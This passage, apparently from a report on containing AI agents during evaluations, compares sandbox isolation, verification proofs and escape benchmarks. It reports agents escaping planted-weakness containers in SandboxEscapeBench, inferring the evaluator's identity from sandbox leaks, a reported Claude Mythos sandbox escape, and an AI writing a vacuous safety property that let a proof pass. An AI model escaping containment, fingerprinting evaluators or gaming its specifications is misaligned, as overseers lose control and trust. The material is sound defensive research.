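| microsandbox (microVM) | 25 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Updated every 1–3 months |
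| gVisor (user-space kernel) | 41 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | Current |
| Daytona (container) | 62 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 5 | Current |

The system-call counts follow the order of strength expected from the designs, with the microVMs lowest and the container highest. The 14-feature count doesn't follow that order, and it is easy to misread. Microsandbox and Daytona both score 11, but microsandbox's programs reach those features in the guest's own kernel, while Daytona's reach them in the host's. The same flaw would compromise one disposable guest in microsandbox but possibly the whole machine in Daytona.

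The designs also differ in what they leak about the host. Daytona's containers could read the serial numbers of the host's disks, which identify the machine permanently. The two gVisor leaks, the host's total memory and its model name, come from files that the Sentry doesn't yet imitate. An agent can use leaks like these to learn where it is running, though they don't let anything out of the sandbox. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in April 2026 that an agent with almost no outside network access could still work out the names of the institute and the operator from details left in its sandbox.

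Daytona scores poorly for layering mostly because it starts every container in privileged mode, which rules out four of the seven restrictions. The underlying container engine works with all seven. The layering results are partly inferred, though, because Andronchik and Lokhmakov read the source code to see whether an operator could add a restriction but did not check that the sandbox would still work afterwards.

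The patching results are probably the most useful to an evaluator. Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor developers published fixes on the same day the flaws were announced. But arrakis had stayed on one version of Cloud Hypervisor for 12 releases, two of which fixed serious flaws. E2B's default version for self-hosting had lacked a fix for a serious Firecracker flaw for at least 44 days. Daytona, which has the weakest type of boundary, was up to date. gVisor's developers tend to fix flaws quietly, and users who kept up with its releases had four recent fixes between 165 and 458 days before the flaws became public.

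Published flaws are a poor guide to the engines' relative safety because there are so few. In the two years to 20 May 2026, Daytona's container engine had four, all of a kind that could let code affect the host. gVisor had three, none of that kind. Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor had two each, and three of those four were potential escapes. The earlier assumption that Firecracker had no published escape-type flaw stopped being true in 2026, although nobody had publicly demonstrated a complete host takeover through the new ones.

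Libkrun's lack of published flaws is not evidence of safety, because Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no sign that anyone was looking for them, either through published research or through fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to find crashes. Of the five engines, only gVisor has continuous fuzzing with public results. Cloud Hypervisor's developers wrote a fuzzing program for the component that contained its most serious flaw, but their automatic checks compiled the program without ever running it. An outside auditor found the flaw by hand.

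Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to rank the products overall. On resistance to escape alone, they rate gVisor the only product that qualifies without caveats and Daytona the only one that fails. They attempted no escapes, so the ratings are based on each product's design and history. They also assumed an operator who runs untrusted code on their own machines, and left out leaks through shared processors. Still, the results are a good reason not to choose a sandbox by its type alone. For example, an evaluator who picked arrakis because microVMs are stronger than containers would have got an engine more than a year old.

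### Matching isolation to the test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built its Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit because existing sandboxes were too limited for testing agents. Some could run Python code securely but gave the agent no access to files or the internet. The toolkit, released in August 2025, connects Inspect to three kinds of environment: Docker containers for getting started, Kubernetes for larger and more complicated set-ups, and full virtual machines, run through Proxmox, for high-risk tests. To choose between them, evaluators can follow a written protocol for rating a test on tooling, host and network.

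The institute's main concern at the time was that agents would damage infrastructure by accident, but it was also running more tests in which agents deliberately tried to escape. Accidents and deliberate escapes need different boundaries. A container without network access is reasonable for a test of bug fixing. If the test measures hacking skill with the model's refusals turned off, a virtual machine is a better choice, because escaping requires the same skill. If the task is to break out of a container, that container should sit inside a virtual machine, so that an agent can succeed without reaching anything real. The *Engineering Playbook* that AISI published in June 2026 makes this a general rule, "matching containment to the risk of the work".

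Inspect sends commands in from outside, so nothing runs in the sandbox unless Inspect starts it. But tools that evaluators write themselves are not automatically sandboxed. The UK AI Security Institute explains that a tool's code runs in the same process as the evaluation, and only the work it explicitly passes to the sandbox runs in the container. A custom tool that opens a file in the usual Python way opens it on the evaluators' computer, even if the test's configuration specifies a Docker sandbox. Inspect's built-in "local" environment provides no isolation.

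By default, Inspect does not allow a container to write to a shared folder on the host. An agent with that access might change the configuration of later tests and give them more privileges than the evaluators intended. The institute also advises against relying on an unprivileged user account to contain an adversarial model, since a capable model may gain administrator rights in its container. Inspect checks that Docker is recent enough to support the features it needs, but does not check for security updates. Evaluators who forget to install those updates could end up in the same position as arrakis's users.

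The choice of environment can also change what a setting does. With Docker, turning the network off removes the container's network interface. On METR's Kubernetes platform, the same configuration line sets a network policy, and with other providers the effect depends on how the provider and operator have configured them. METR tells its users to verify the isolation before relying on it.

### Credentials, downloads, records and limits

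Even a secure sandbox gives little protection if the evaluators leave a password inside it. The model's API key belongs with the harness, which makes the calls, and the container doesn't need it. A less obvious weak point on cloud computers is the metadata server, an internal address from which programs can often obtain credentials. Kubernetes offers a policy that rejects any sandbox sharing its host's network, partly to keep agents from reaching this address. In the coding sandboxes that the University of Cambridge describes for its staff, secrets stay out unless the user passes them in, and the Claude login token stays on the host.

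Package downloads are the usual reason for leaving the network on. Evaluators can avoid needing it by installing all packages when they build the container's image, before the agent starts. They should also identify the image by its digest, a fingerprint of its exact contents, because a name such as "python:3.12" can refer to a different image next month. However, an image fixed this way gets no security updates until somebody changes the digest. For computers without internet access, Inspect has a mode that uses only images already on the machine and reports any missing ones before the first test.

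Logs belong outside the sandbox, where the agent can't edit them, but they may still be incomplete. Inspect keeps at most 10 megabytes of output from a command by default, and its built-in environments drop the beginning of anything longer without raising an error. A grader that searches the output for a forbidden action could therefore miss one. The institute suggests writing long output to a file and reading it separately. Inspect's trace log also records when each command started and ended, which helps to find commands that never finished.

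The grader needs protection from the files an agent leaves behind as well as from the agent itself. Copying the tests into the container only after the agent has finished keeps them secret, but they then run alongside those files, which might include a modified copy of Python. It is safer to copy the repaired program into a second, clean container and run the tests there. *Sandboxing Agent Code* (2026) recommends treating every file that comes out of a sandbox as untrusted until it has been scanned and validated, including files that only the grader reads.

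Resetting the sandbox between runs prevents the persistence that worried Chen and colleagues and keeps the results independent, because one attempt can't benefit from files left by another. Inspect follows the usual practice of creating a new sandbox for each run, and NVIDIA's *Sandbox Orchestration* describes a harness that gives every problem its own. But an interrupted run can leave containers behind, and evaluators sometimes keep them to look for bugs, so the clean-up needs its own check.

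Time limits have to come from outside the sandbox because, as *Sandboxing Agent Code* notes, a program can ignore a timer within its own process or start other processes that outlive it. The number of processes needs its own limit, separate from the one on memory. The container's limits don't apply to the model, which can use up a large budget while the container sits idle. AISI's *Inspect AI* documentation describes separate caps on messages, tokens (the units of text for which providers charge) and elapsed seconds. Any of these caps can affect the result. If an agent runs out of time before fixing a bug, the test has measured what it can do in that time, so a report of the score should include the limits.

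### A specification for the program-repair test

Evaluators can put all of this into a short specification before choosing software. A guide from AI Engineer recommends writing it as claims that a mechanism can enforce, with evidence required for each. The specification below covers the program-repair test with the planted instruction. It uses gVisor because the program makes few system calls and would lose little speed, although a plain container would be defensible for a task this mild. The limits on time, processes and messages are illustrative.

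| Resource | Access allowed | Mechanism | Check before the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, notes and decoy | Read and change copies | The harness copies them into a new container | The originals are unchanged after a trial run |
| Other files on the host | None | No shared folders | The list of mounted folders shows none from the host |
| Host kernel | Only through the Sentry | The container runs under gVisor | The kernel version shown inside differs from the host's |
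| Network | None | The container has no network interface | A trial connection fails |
| Tools | One shell tool | The harness offers no others, and none that run on the provider's servers | The tool list in the transcript has one entry |
| Packages | Those already in the image | An image built in advance and fixed by its digest | The digest matches the record |
| Credentials | The decoy password only | The model key stays with the harness | A search of the container's files and settings finds no real key |
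| Processor and memory | One core, half a gigabyte | Control groups | A program that asks for more memory fails |
| Processes | 100 | A process limit on the container | A harmless program cannot start the 101st |
| Time | 30 seconds a command, 15 minutes in all | A timer in the harness | A command that waits for a minute stops early |
| Model use | 50 messages | A message limit in the harness | A trial run stops at the limit |
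| Command output | 10 megabytes | The harness cuts off the excess | A longer output triggers a warning in the log |
| Evaluators' tests | None | A second container, started after the agent stops | The agent's container has no copy |
| Transcript | No access | The harness stores it outside the container | A search inside the container does not find it |
| Anything left after the run | None | The harness deletes both containers | The list of running containers is empty |

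Inspect doesn't supply the warning in the output row, so the evaluators would have to add it. The network check also needs a control, since a trial connection can also fail because of a typing mistake or a remote server that is down. The evaluators should run the same command in a container that has network access and confirm that it succeeds.

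## Proving that a boundary holds, 2009 to 2026

If evaluators try to connect to the network before a test and fail, they have checked only one attempt. An agent may make hundreds during the test, including some the evaluators never thought of. A proof can cover all of them, but only if somebody can describe the sandbox precisely enough.

A proof that a sandbox's boundary holds needs a model, a property and an argument. The model lists the states the sandbox can be in and the actions that move it between states. The property is a statement about those states, such as "nothing from the agent has reached the internet". The argument shows that no sequence of permitted actions, however long, leads to a state in which the property is false. Because the argument covers every action the agent could take, it doesn't depend on predicting what the agent will do, so the undecidability of program behaviour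 is no obstacle.

### Two runs and a shared package store

Suppose evaluators run two tests, A and B, at the same time. Both runs get software from a shared package store, P, and can save packages there. X is the outside world. Information can flow along four arrows: A→P, P→A, B→P and P→B. The evaluators want two properties:

- **Sealing:** nothing from either run reaches X.
- **Separation:** nothing from one run reaches the other, since a run that picked up hints from its neighbour would spoil the results.

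In the model, A, B, P and X each have a set of labels, written *L*(A), *L*(B) and so on, that records whose information may have reached them. At the start, *L*(A) = {A}, *L*(B) = {B}, and *L*(P) and *L*(X) are empty. The only kind of action is to send something along an arrow *u*→*v*, which adds the labels in *L*(*u*) to *L*(*v*).

Sealing can be proved in two lines. *L*(X) is empty at the start, and only an arrow that ends at X could change it. There is no such arrow, so *L*(X) stays empty after any number of actions. "*L*(X) is empty" is therefore an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no action can make false.

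Separation fails when A sends something to P and P sends it on to B, because *L*(B) then contains A. A program called a model checker can find this failure by trying every action from the starting state, then every action from each new state, until no new states appear. This model has nine reachable states, and in three of them something from A has reached B.

Now suppose that somebody sets P to fetch missing packages from the internet. A request has to name the package, so it carries information out, and the model gains the arrow P→X. The proof of sealing breaks at the claim that no arrow ends at X. A can now affect the outside world in two steps, even though A itself has no network connection. (A shared package service played a part in one of the real incidents of 2026.)

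Some checkers examine only sequences of actions up to a fixed length. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes such a check for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts. It treats the language model as an adversary that may emit anything, and it guarantees that no session up to the chosen length breaks the rule. Such a check would miss the leak through P with a limit of one action but find it with a limit of two. Agents can make hundreds of tool calls, so evaluators need either a high limit or an invariant, which covers sessions of any length.

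The evaluators can fix both problems by copying a fixed snapshot of P into each run before it starts. A then has its own store P₁, B has P₂, and the arrows are A→P₁, P₁→A, B→P₂ and P₂→B. Sealing holds for the same reason as before. Separation also holds, but proving it takes a stronger statement than "*L*(B) does not contain A", which doesn't rule out a state in which P₂ already holds something from A and is about to send it to B. The stronger statement is "neither *L*(B) nor *L*(P₂) contains A". It is true at the start, and every action preserves it because the only arrows that end at B or P₂ come from P₂ or B. The same argument with the names exchanged shows that nothing from B reaches A. Finding a statement that every action preserves is easy with four arrows, but it is most of the work in proofs about real systems.

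### The arrow that nobody drew

Both properties now hold in the model. But if A and B share a processor, A can slow B down by using more processor time, and B can measure the delay. This is one of Lampson's covert channels. The model has no arrow A→B to represent it, so A can signal B even though the proof is correct.

This is the simplest form of the specification gap. If somebody adds the arrow, a model checker will immediately report that separation fails. But a checker cannot detect that the arrow is missing, because it has access only to the model. Finding the omission takes a person who knows how processors behave, or an experiment on the real machine.

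How much the missing arrow matters depends on the test. A slow signal between two runs of a bug-fixing task might distort a score slightly. The arrow P→X is far more serious because it gives the agent a way out of the sandbox, but it is also easier to notice, since somebody had to configure it.

### seL4: a proof about real code

A proof about a diagram of a sandbox doesn't show that the sandbox's software matches the diagram. The best-known attempt to prove such a match concerns seL4, a microkernel (a kernel cut down to the few functions that must run with full control of the hardware). Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C always behave as an abstract specification allows. They believed it was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel.

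The proof uses Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. People write the steps of the argument, and the program checks that each one follows from the last. This takes much more labour than model checking, but it works on systems with too many states to search.

The proof is a refinement proof, which links a detailed description of a system to a simpler one. It shows that every move the detailed system can make has a matching move in the simpler system, after which the two states still correspond. The detailed system can therefore do nothing that the simpler one could not. Klein and colleagues did this twice, from the C code to a detailed design and from that design to the abstract specification. Their model lets user programs change anything they have access to, in any way, so the proof covers buggy and malicious programs and would cover an AI agent without any change.

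The proof also required more than 150 invariants. In the stage that linked the design to the abstract specification, work on invariants took 80% of the effort and matching moves took 20%. The whole proof took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for writing the kernel itself. Of those 20 person-years, 11 were specific to seL4, and most of the rest went into reusable tools.

Student projects and an adaptation to another processor found 16 defects in the C code before the main verification work began, and verification then found another 144. Many of the defects had simple causes, such as typing mistakes, but could still crash the kernel or open a security hole.

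Changing verified code takes a lot of work. Adding a simple system call took a day, plus less than a week to repair the proof. A change to how programs reply to each other's messages affected under 5% of the code but broke many invariants, and took about a year of one person's work to re-verify. This would be a serious problem for sandbox software whose developers release a new version every month or two.

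The 2009 proof shows that the code matches the specification, but the specification might still allow leaks. Two later proofs address this. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell et al., 2011) shows that programs can't change data without permission, and sets an upper bound on how their access rights can grow. The arrows in the package-store model were fixed by assumption. That assumption has to be proved for a running system, where a program might acquire new access rights, which would add an arrow.

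Murray, Matichuk and colleagues then proved in *seL4* (2013) that the kernel enforces a policy on information flow. The policy is a graph much like the one above, with partitions (groups of programs) in place of the runs. They proved a variant of intransitive noninterference, assuming that all user programs are malicious and working together. They found no leaks that required them to correct the kernel's code, but they had to extend its scheduler, which decides what runs next. They also identified several features that the operator must keep from being used between partitions. Some of these weren't obvious, such as a deletion in one partition that another can notice.

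The extended scheduler runs the partitions in a fixed order, with fixed time slices, so the order reveals nothing about what any of them is doing. But a partition that makes a system call just before its slice ends can overrun, and the next one then starts late. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this channel but leave it and the hardware's other timing effects outside the proof, so their real kernel has the same missing arrow as the toy model. They argue that nobody can fully exclude timing channels on ordinary modern hardware, and that the realistic aim is to reduce how much information they carry.

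### What the seL4 proofs leave out

Some of the original assumptions are no longer needed. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a further proof that the compiled program matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Other assumptions remain, as Heiser explains in *seL4* (2026), a review of the kernel's reliability. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* and *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) give some further details.

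| Outside the proofs | Position in 2026 | What it means for a test of an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Several processor cores | The proofs cover one core; work on more is under way | Using a modern server fully means running an unproved configuration |
| Timing | A proof of "time protection" is under way | Runs on one machine may be able to signal to each other |
| Devices that access memory directly | No verified configuration includes the hardware that restricts them | A network card or disk controller could bypass the kernel's protection |
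| Start-up code | People review it by hand | A mistake could leave the boundary wrong from the beginning |
| Hardware faults | Outside the scope of any software proof | A faulty or manipulated chip can break any guarantee |

The 2026 release of seL4 17.0.0 shows why this list matters. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the release concentrated on fixing problems in unverified configurations and on auditing code that the proofs do not cover, even in verified configurations. It included security fixes, and the foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of the problems. An operator who had heard only that seL4 was "verified" could easily have been running some of the affected code. The announcement reports no failure in anything the proofs cover, which is mildly encouraging, but it would be stronger evidence if the audit had examined the proved code equally closely.

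Evaluators could use seL4 and keep Linux, because the kernel can run Linux inside a virtual machine. Each virtual machine has its own monitor, which according to Heiser cannot break the isolation between machines. An agent that took over its Linux guest completely would still have to get past the verified kernel. In 2026 the verification company Proofcraft extended the confidentiality proof to 64-bit Arm processors, including the virtual processors that guest systems use. Covering virtual processors matters because their contents sit in physical registers and may still be there when the next program runs.

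This work is still some way from a product that evaluators could install. Heiser concedes that seL4 is hard to use because it has no file system, network functions or device drivers. Other groups are building these on top of it. Carrels, a research prototype, creates and destroys isolated containers on seL4 while the system runs. The company Neutrality is developing a cloud hosting platform with a proof of isolation between customers. The five sandbox products that Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared all rely on the Linux kernel.

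### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes making proofs of this kind a general basis for AI safety. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee produced from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the system affects its surroundings. The specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the package-store example, the arrows are the world model, the two properties are the specification, and the model checker is the verifier. The definition also accepts guarantees weaker than a proof, such as a reliable upper bound on the probability of a violation.

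The case for proof is strongest for containment. A test only samples a model's behaviour, and the model may act differently if it knows it is being tested. A proof that covers every possible action holds however intelligent the model is and whether or not it knows it is being tested. The model can escape only if the description of the system used in the proof is wrong.

Critics can reasonably attack the world model a proof relies on. Dalrymple and colleagues want this model to include every future effect relevant to the specification, and to err on the side of including too much. This seems feasible if the specification is "no packet leaves this machine". If it is "no human comes to harm", the model would have to include what people do after reading the agent's answers, and nobody knows how to write such a model. A proof about a sandbox therefore doesn't settle the old worry that an Oracle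 could cause harm through its permitted answers.

If evaluators draw an arrow wherever they can't exclude a flow, any two runs on one processor get a timing arrow, and separation becomes impossible to prove. The evaluators then have to separate the hardware or settle for a limit on how fast information can leak. A limit in bits per second fits the definition because it is a quantitative guarantee, but somebody has to establish the limit by measurement or from a model of the processor.

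People who work on verification make similar points. Heiser writes that nobody can prove a specification has all the properties people expect of it, because the expectations are informal. Anjana Rajan argued in a keynote for the 2026 seL4 summit that every component may behave as proved while the whole system remains unpredictable. The full programme is unlikely to overcome these objections soon, but they matter much less for a sealed test, where the system is small and the evaluators choose what goes into it.

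### Proving the harness

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, apply the idea to the harness. They verified the core loop of PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The model appears in the proof as a procedure with no body, which may return any action of the permitted types. The safety policy is a condition

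Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′)

on the state *s* before a step, the agent's action *a*, the resulting outside effect *e* (which may be "none") and the state *s*′ afterwards. Their theorem is that Π holds at every step, for every sequence of actions. For PocketFlow, Π allows the agent to read files only inside its workspace, to call only the tools on a list, and to take only a limited number of steps.

The theorem applies to a running system only if every outside effect passes through the verified loop. Its guarantee also depends heavily on how narrow the actions are. PocketFlow's interface had four kinds of action, and Moon and Varshney point out that with a general-purpose shell, the guarantee would restrict the system only to whatever the shell can do.

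This limits its use for the program-repair test, where the agent's one tool is a shell. A proof that the harness passes on only shell commands would be nearly worthless. Even with narrower tools for reading a file, editing a file and running the tests, a coding test would still need an enforced boundary underneath. Running the tests executes code that the agent has edited, and that code can attempt anything the operating system permits. Moon and Varshney likewise recommend using their method together with a sandbox. The method would add more to a test of an assistant that can only search a database and draft replies, for example.

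### A solver for sandbox code

Fully verifying a sandbox may take too much work, but evaluators can still rule out particular kinds of mistake. In April 2026, after Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model had escaped from a sandbox in a test, *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (Blain, 2026) proposed doing this with Z3. Z3 is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that takes a list of conditions on numbers and other data and either finds values that satisfy them all or shows that none exist. Blain works for a verification company, and the paper presents a tool, COBALT, with the same name as the company's verification business, so Blain has an interest in the conclusion.

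In one of the paper's examples, a program reserves memory for *n* items of 16 bytes each and stores the product 16*n* in 32 bits. The largest number that fits in 32 bits is just below 2³², or about 4.3 billion, and larger results wrap round to smaller ones. Blain used Z3 to search for an *n* that makes this happen. It returned *n* = 572,662,302, for which the stored product is 572,662,240, smaller than *n*. The program would reserve far too little memory and then write past the end of it. When Blain added the condition that *n* is at most 268,435,455, Z3 reported that no such value exists, which proves that enforcing this limit fixes the bug.

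Blain reports findings of this general kind in four established programs, which are two NASA flight-software frameworks, the encryption library wolfSSL and the messaging server Mosquitto. The wolfSSL developers confirmed theirs and merged a fix, though no security impact was confirmed. Mosquitto's maintainers acknowledged the report. Blain lists the NASA findings only as disclosed, but elsewhere describes all the submitted findings as acknowledged.

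This is decent evidence that the tool finds arithmetic mistakes in real code, but very weak evidence about AI sandboxes, since none of the four programs is one. Blain had no access to the code of Anthropic's sandbox, and Anthropic has not published what kind of flaw it had. The claim that a scan would have caught the flaw rests on three assumptions, which Blain states: that the source code was available in C or C++, that the flaw was arithmetic, and that it matched a pattern the tool checks for. COBALT could examine the Linux kernel, which is mostly written in C, but not Firecracker, which is written in Rust, or gVisor, which is written in Go.

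Z3's results are also limited because each of Blain's encodings covers only a few lines of code. If Z3 finds a dangerous value, an earlier check in the full program may already exclude it, and Blain did not measure how often this produces false alarms. If Z3 finds none, the arithmetic in those lines is safe under the stated conditions, but the rest of the program may still be faulty.

### When an AI writes the proof

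So few boundaries have proofs mainly because proofs take so much work. Heiser says the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If the specification grew in line with the code, Firecracker's roughly 50,000 lines would take about 33 times as much work as seL4's 8,700, or some 360 person-years. This estimate is crude, and dividing the code into independent modules would reduce it, but it explains why nobody has tried to write such a proof by hand for a whole Linux system, which has tens of millions of lines.

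Machine-checked proof is unusually well suited to AI labour because nobody has to trust the author: a wrong step fails the check whether a person or a language model wrote it. Isabelle can also export its proofs for a small independent program to check again. In Moon and Varshney's project, two Claude models wrote the specification, the model of the system and the proof. The four runs used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens each, and Dafny checked each path through the program in under three seconds. PocketFlow's loop is tiny compared with a kernel, so this doesn't show that AI could have done the 11 person-years of work on seL4. Moon and Varshney regard larger frameworks, with dozens of kinds of action, as the real test.

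Even so, AI could take over the most laborious part of the work. Most of the effort on seL4 went into invariants and proof steps, which a machine can check. Repairing proofs after each change is the same kind of work, and making repairs easier might help sandbox developers more than making the first proof easier. At the 2026 seL4 summit, Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, a company that sells a system based on seL4, argued that AI is rapidly lowering the barrier to using formal methods.

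Klein and colleagues spent about four person-months on seL4's abstract specification, under 2% of the effort that went into the proof. If proofs come to need almost no human effort, most of the remaining work will be deciding what to prove and whether the model matches the machine, neither of which a proof checker can do.

In Moon and Varshney's experiment, the AI normally wrote the safety property without seeing the program's source code, so that it couldn't simply describe what the program already did. In a comparison without this restriction, the AI found no suitable place in the supplied template to record one agent's actions, and left the nearest field empty. The property required every entry in that field to be safe, so with no entries it was true whatever the agent did. Dafny accepted the proof, and three automated checks meant to catch bad specifications didn't catch the flaw.

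The package-store model could fail in the same way. If it did not record what arrives at X, *L*(X) would always be empty, and the proof of sealing would succeed even with the arrow P→X in place. Evaluators can check for this by deliberately adding a flow that should violate the property and running the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the property as modeled does not detect the flow it is meant to rule out.

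## Testing whether a boundary holds, 2025 and 2026

The experimental counterpart to testing a proof by adding a forbidden flow is to run hostile code in the real sandbox and see what gets through. This can reveal flows missing from the diagram, because it tests the actual machine and configuration. But evaluators then have to judge how strongly a list of failed attempts supports the claim that the boundary holds.

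### Fifty-one attempts

In *SandboxEval*, Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025) wrote 51 short Python programs, each of which tries something that a test environment might need to prevent. The suite is meant for the grading step, when a harness runs code from a model's answer. They had noticed that researchers sometimes run such code on a personal laptop with few or no protections.

They tried the suite on Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff runs untrusted code under gVisor as an ordinary user, limits its time and resources, and blocks nearly all network traffic.

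| What the programs attempt | Number | Example | Result on Dyff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn about the system | 10 | Read the environment variables | Seven succeeded, three failed |
| Explore folders and file details | 9 | List everything under the root folder | Succeeded, but reached only the container's own files |
| Change files or permissions | 17 | Give everyone access to a file | Writing possible in two system folders only |
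| Communicate with the outside | 8 | Send an email | All blocked |
| Do damage | 7 | Shut the machine down | All blocked |

The results mostly confirmed that Dyff's configuration worked as intended. However, some environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to a program, contained keys and internet addresses. This discovery led to a review of what the container needed. Neither gVisor nor the network block could have prevented the exposure, because the platform had put the values inside the boundary.

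Most of the other successful reads are harmless, since many programs need to know the time zone or the amount of memory. Small disclosures can add up, though. The UK AI Security Institute's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that the agent that worked out the institute's name also reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. Testing each fact separately doesn't measure what an agent can infer from them together.

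All the communication attempts succeeded on a research laptop, which served as a control. The evidence about damage is weaker because Rabin and colleagues often used a harmless substitute for the real action, to avoid wrecking a system that might be badly configured. For example, they checked whether a program had permission to change a file instead of changing it. They acknowledge that these substitutes indicate a risk but don't show what the real action would do.

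The suite also can't adapt, whereas an agent that fails 51 times can use the error messages to choose its next attempt. Rabin and colleagues asked three small Code Llama models to write further tests, but only about 16% of the output was valid code before cleaning, and most of the rest was unusable even afterward. That result is weak evidence about current models. By late 2026, OpenAI's strongest models were continually testing the company's own containment.

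### A sandbox inside a sandbox

SandboxEscapeBench, which researchers at AISI and the University of Oxford released in March 2026, measures whether agents can break out of containers. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) put the container under test inside a hardened virtual machine with no known vulnerabilities. Inspect runs outside the virtual machine. The virtual machine holds a file with a secret string, called a flag, which the agent can read only by leaving the container. An agent that reports the correct flag has escaped from the container but is still inside the virtual machine.

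The flag makes success easy to verify, which matters because models can be wrong about whether they have succeeded. One model submitted an average of 21 incorrect flags per attempt. Marchand and colleagues also wrote a working solution for each of the 18 scenarios. Without one, a score of zero might only mean that the scenario was broken.

Leading models could often escape from containers with known weaknesses. Within about two months of the benchmark's publication, a newer model had escaped at least once in every scenario.

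Marchand and colleagues planted a weakness in every container, told the agent that escape was the goal, and left it unmonitored, so their result is not the probability that an agent would escape from a well-maintained sandbox. It mainly shows the risk from old software and careless configuration, both of which Andronchik and Lokhmakov found in products that people use. It provides no evidence about unknown flaws, or about the outer virtual machine, since attacks on that layer were out of scope. According to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, the institute keeps a private set of scenarios for its own tests.

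The benchmark's designers assumed that the planted weakness was the only route to the flag, but during development models found four other routes, which the designers then closed. The containers also had internet access, so the nested arrangement was not sealed. The virtual machine protected the evaluators' computer, but by itself it would not have stopped an agent from contacting other computers.

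### The weakest link

Tests like these produce evidence of uneven quality. On Dyff, for example, the evidence about the network is better than the evidence about damage. The weakest-link rule of Singh and colleagues combines such evidence by capping a claim at the lowest grade among the kinds of evidence it needs. It uses the lowest grade because a kind of evidence counts as necessary only if its failure would invalidate the argument on its own. If an agent can take over the host, the sandbox has failed, however strong the evidence is that the network block works.

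One case study by Singh and colleagues concerns SWaT, a physical water-treatment testbed with real industrial controllers. They assess the claim that a program good at detecting attacks on the testbed would also protect a particular water plant. They grade the evidence as Strong on what the testbed records, how well it contains the attacks and how realistic its network is. They grade it as Weak on whether the attacks resemble those the plant would face and whether results from one plant carry over to another, so the claim as a whole is Weak.

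Averaging the five grades would hide the two weak ones. If Weak counts as 1, Moderate as 2 and Strong as 3, the average is 2.2, which is better than Moderate. Improving only one of the weak grades wouldn't help, because the other would still limit what can be claimed. The evidence can support only the narrower claim that the program detects the recorded attacks on this testbed. The case also shows that a test can be very well contained and still reveal little about the system's behaviour elsewhere.

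Under the rule, someone who falsifies the records gains nothing by inflating a grade already above the minimum. They would have to raise every one of the lowest grades to benefit.

The rule can still overrate an argument, because an argument may be weaker than its weakest assumption. If it needs five independent assumptions and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 59%. Singh and colleagues accept that even a full set of Strong grades doesn't prove that the evidence is sufficient.

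### What 10,000 clean runs show

For a single boundary, evaluators can sometimes use numbers. Suppose that a sandbox has held in *n* independent runs, and that each run had the same probability *p* of a failure. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

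The 3 in the formula is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the formula in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. For smaller samples, solving the equation exactly is better. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, reports no false detections among 20 components and gives the upper limit as 13.9%.

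With no failures in 10,000 runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, or 300 in a million. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean runs. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but these runs alone can't show that.

Whether this is good enough depends on how rare a failure has to be. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how far a clean record should shift somebody's belief from a higher failure rate *p*₁ towards a lower one *p*₀. The odds in favour of the lower rate rise by the factor

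[(1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₁)]ⁿ.

A run of 520 clean trials is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 1 in 200 as if it is 1 in 100. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 1 in 2,000 as at 1 in 1,000. Even 10,000 clean trials are just 1.05 times as likely at 1 in 200,000 as at 1 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that clean results are good evidence about common failures but almost none about very rare ones. This is a problem for sandboxes, where a single escape may be serious.

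A skilled search can be much more informative than a large number of ordinary runs. Kaur illustrates this with invented rates. Applied to a boundary, the example would be a search that finds a way through 90% of the time if the boundary is weak and 10% of the time if it is sound. When that search finds nothing, the odds that the boundary is sound rise ninefold. It would take about 4,400 ordinary trials without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that the failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. But evaluators rarely know a search's success rates, and a search that almost never succeeds against any boundary provides almost no evidence when it fails.

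These calculations all require independent trials, and repeated runs of one sandbox are often far from independent. Suppose evaluators run 100 configurations 100 times each and see no failures, but whether a run fails depends entirely on the configuration. Their 10,000 runs count as only 100 independent trials, so the bound on the share of faulty configurations is 3 in 100.

An agent may also fail to escape for reasons that have little to do with the boundary. In 92% of its failed attempts on SandboxEscapeBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stopped before using its full budget. In all 14 failures by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the sandbox had stopped responding. Marchand and colleagues reasonably counted these crashes as failures to escape, since a crash attracts attention and ends the agent's access, but the crashes are poor evidence that the container was sound.

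### Two layers and a shared cause

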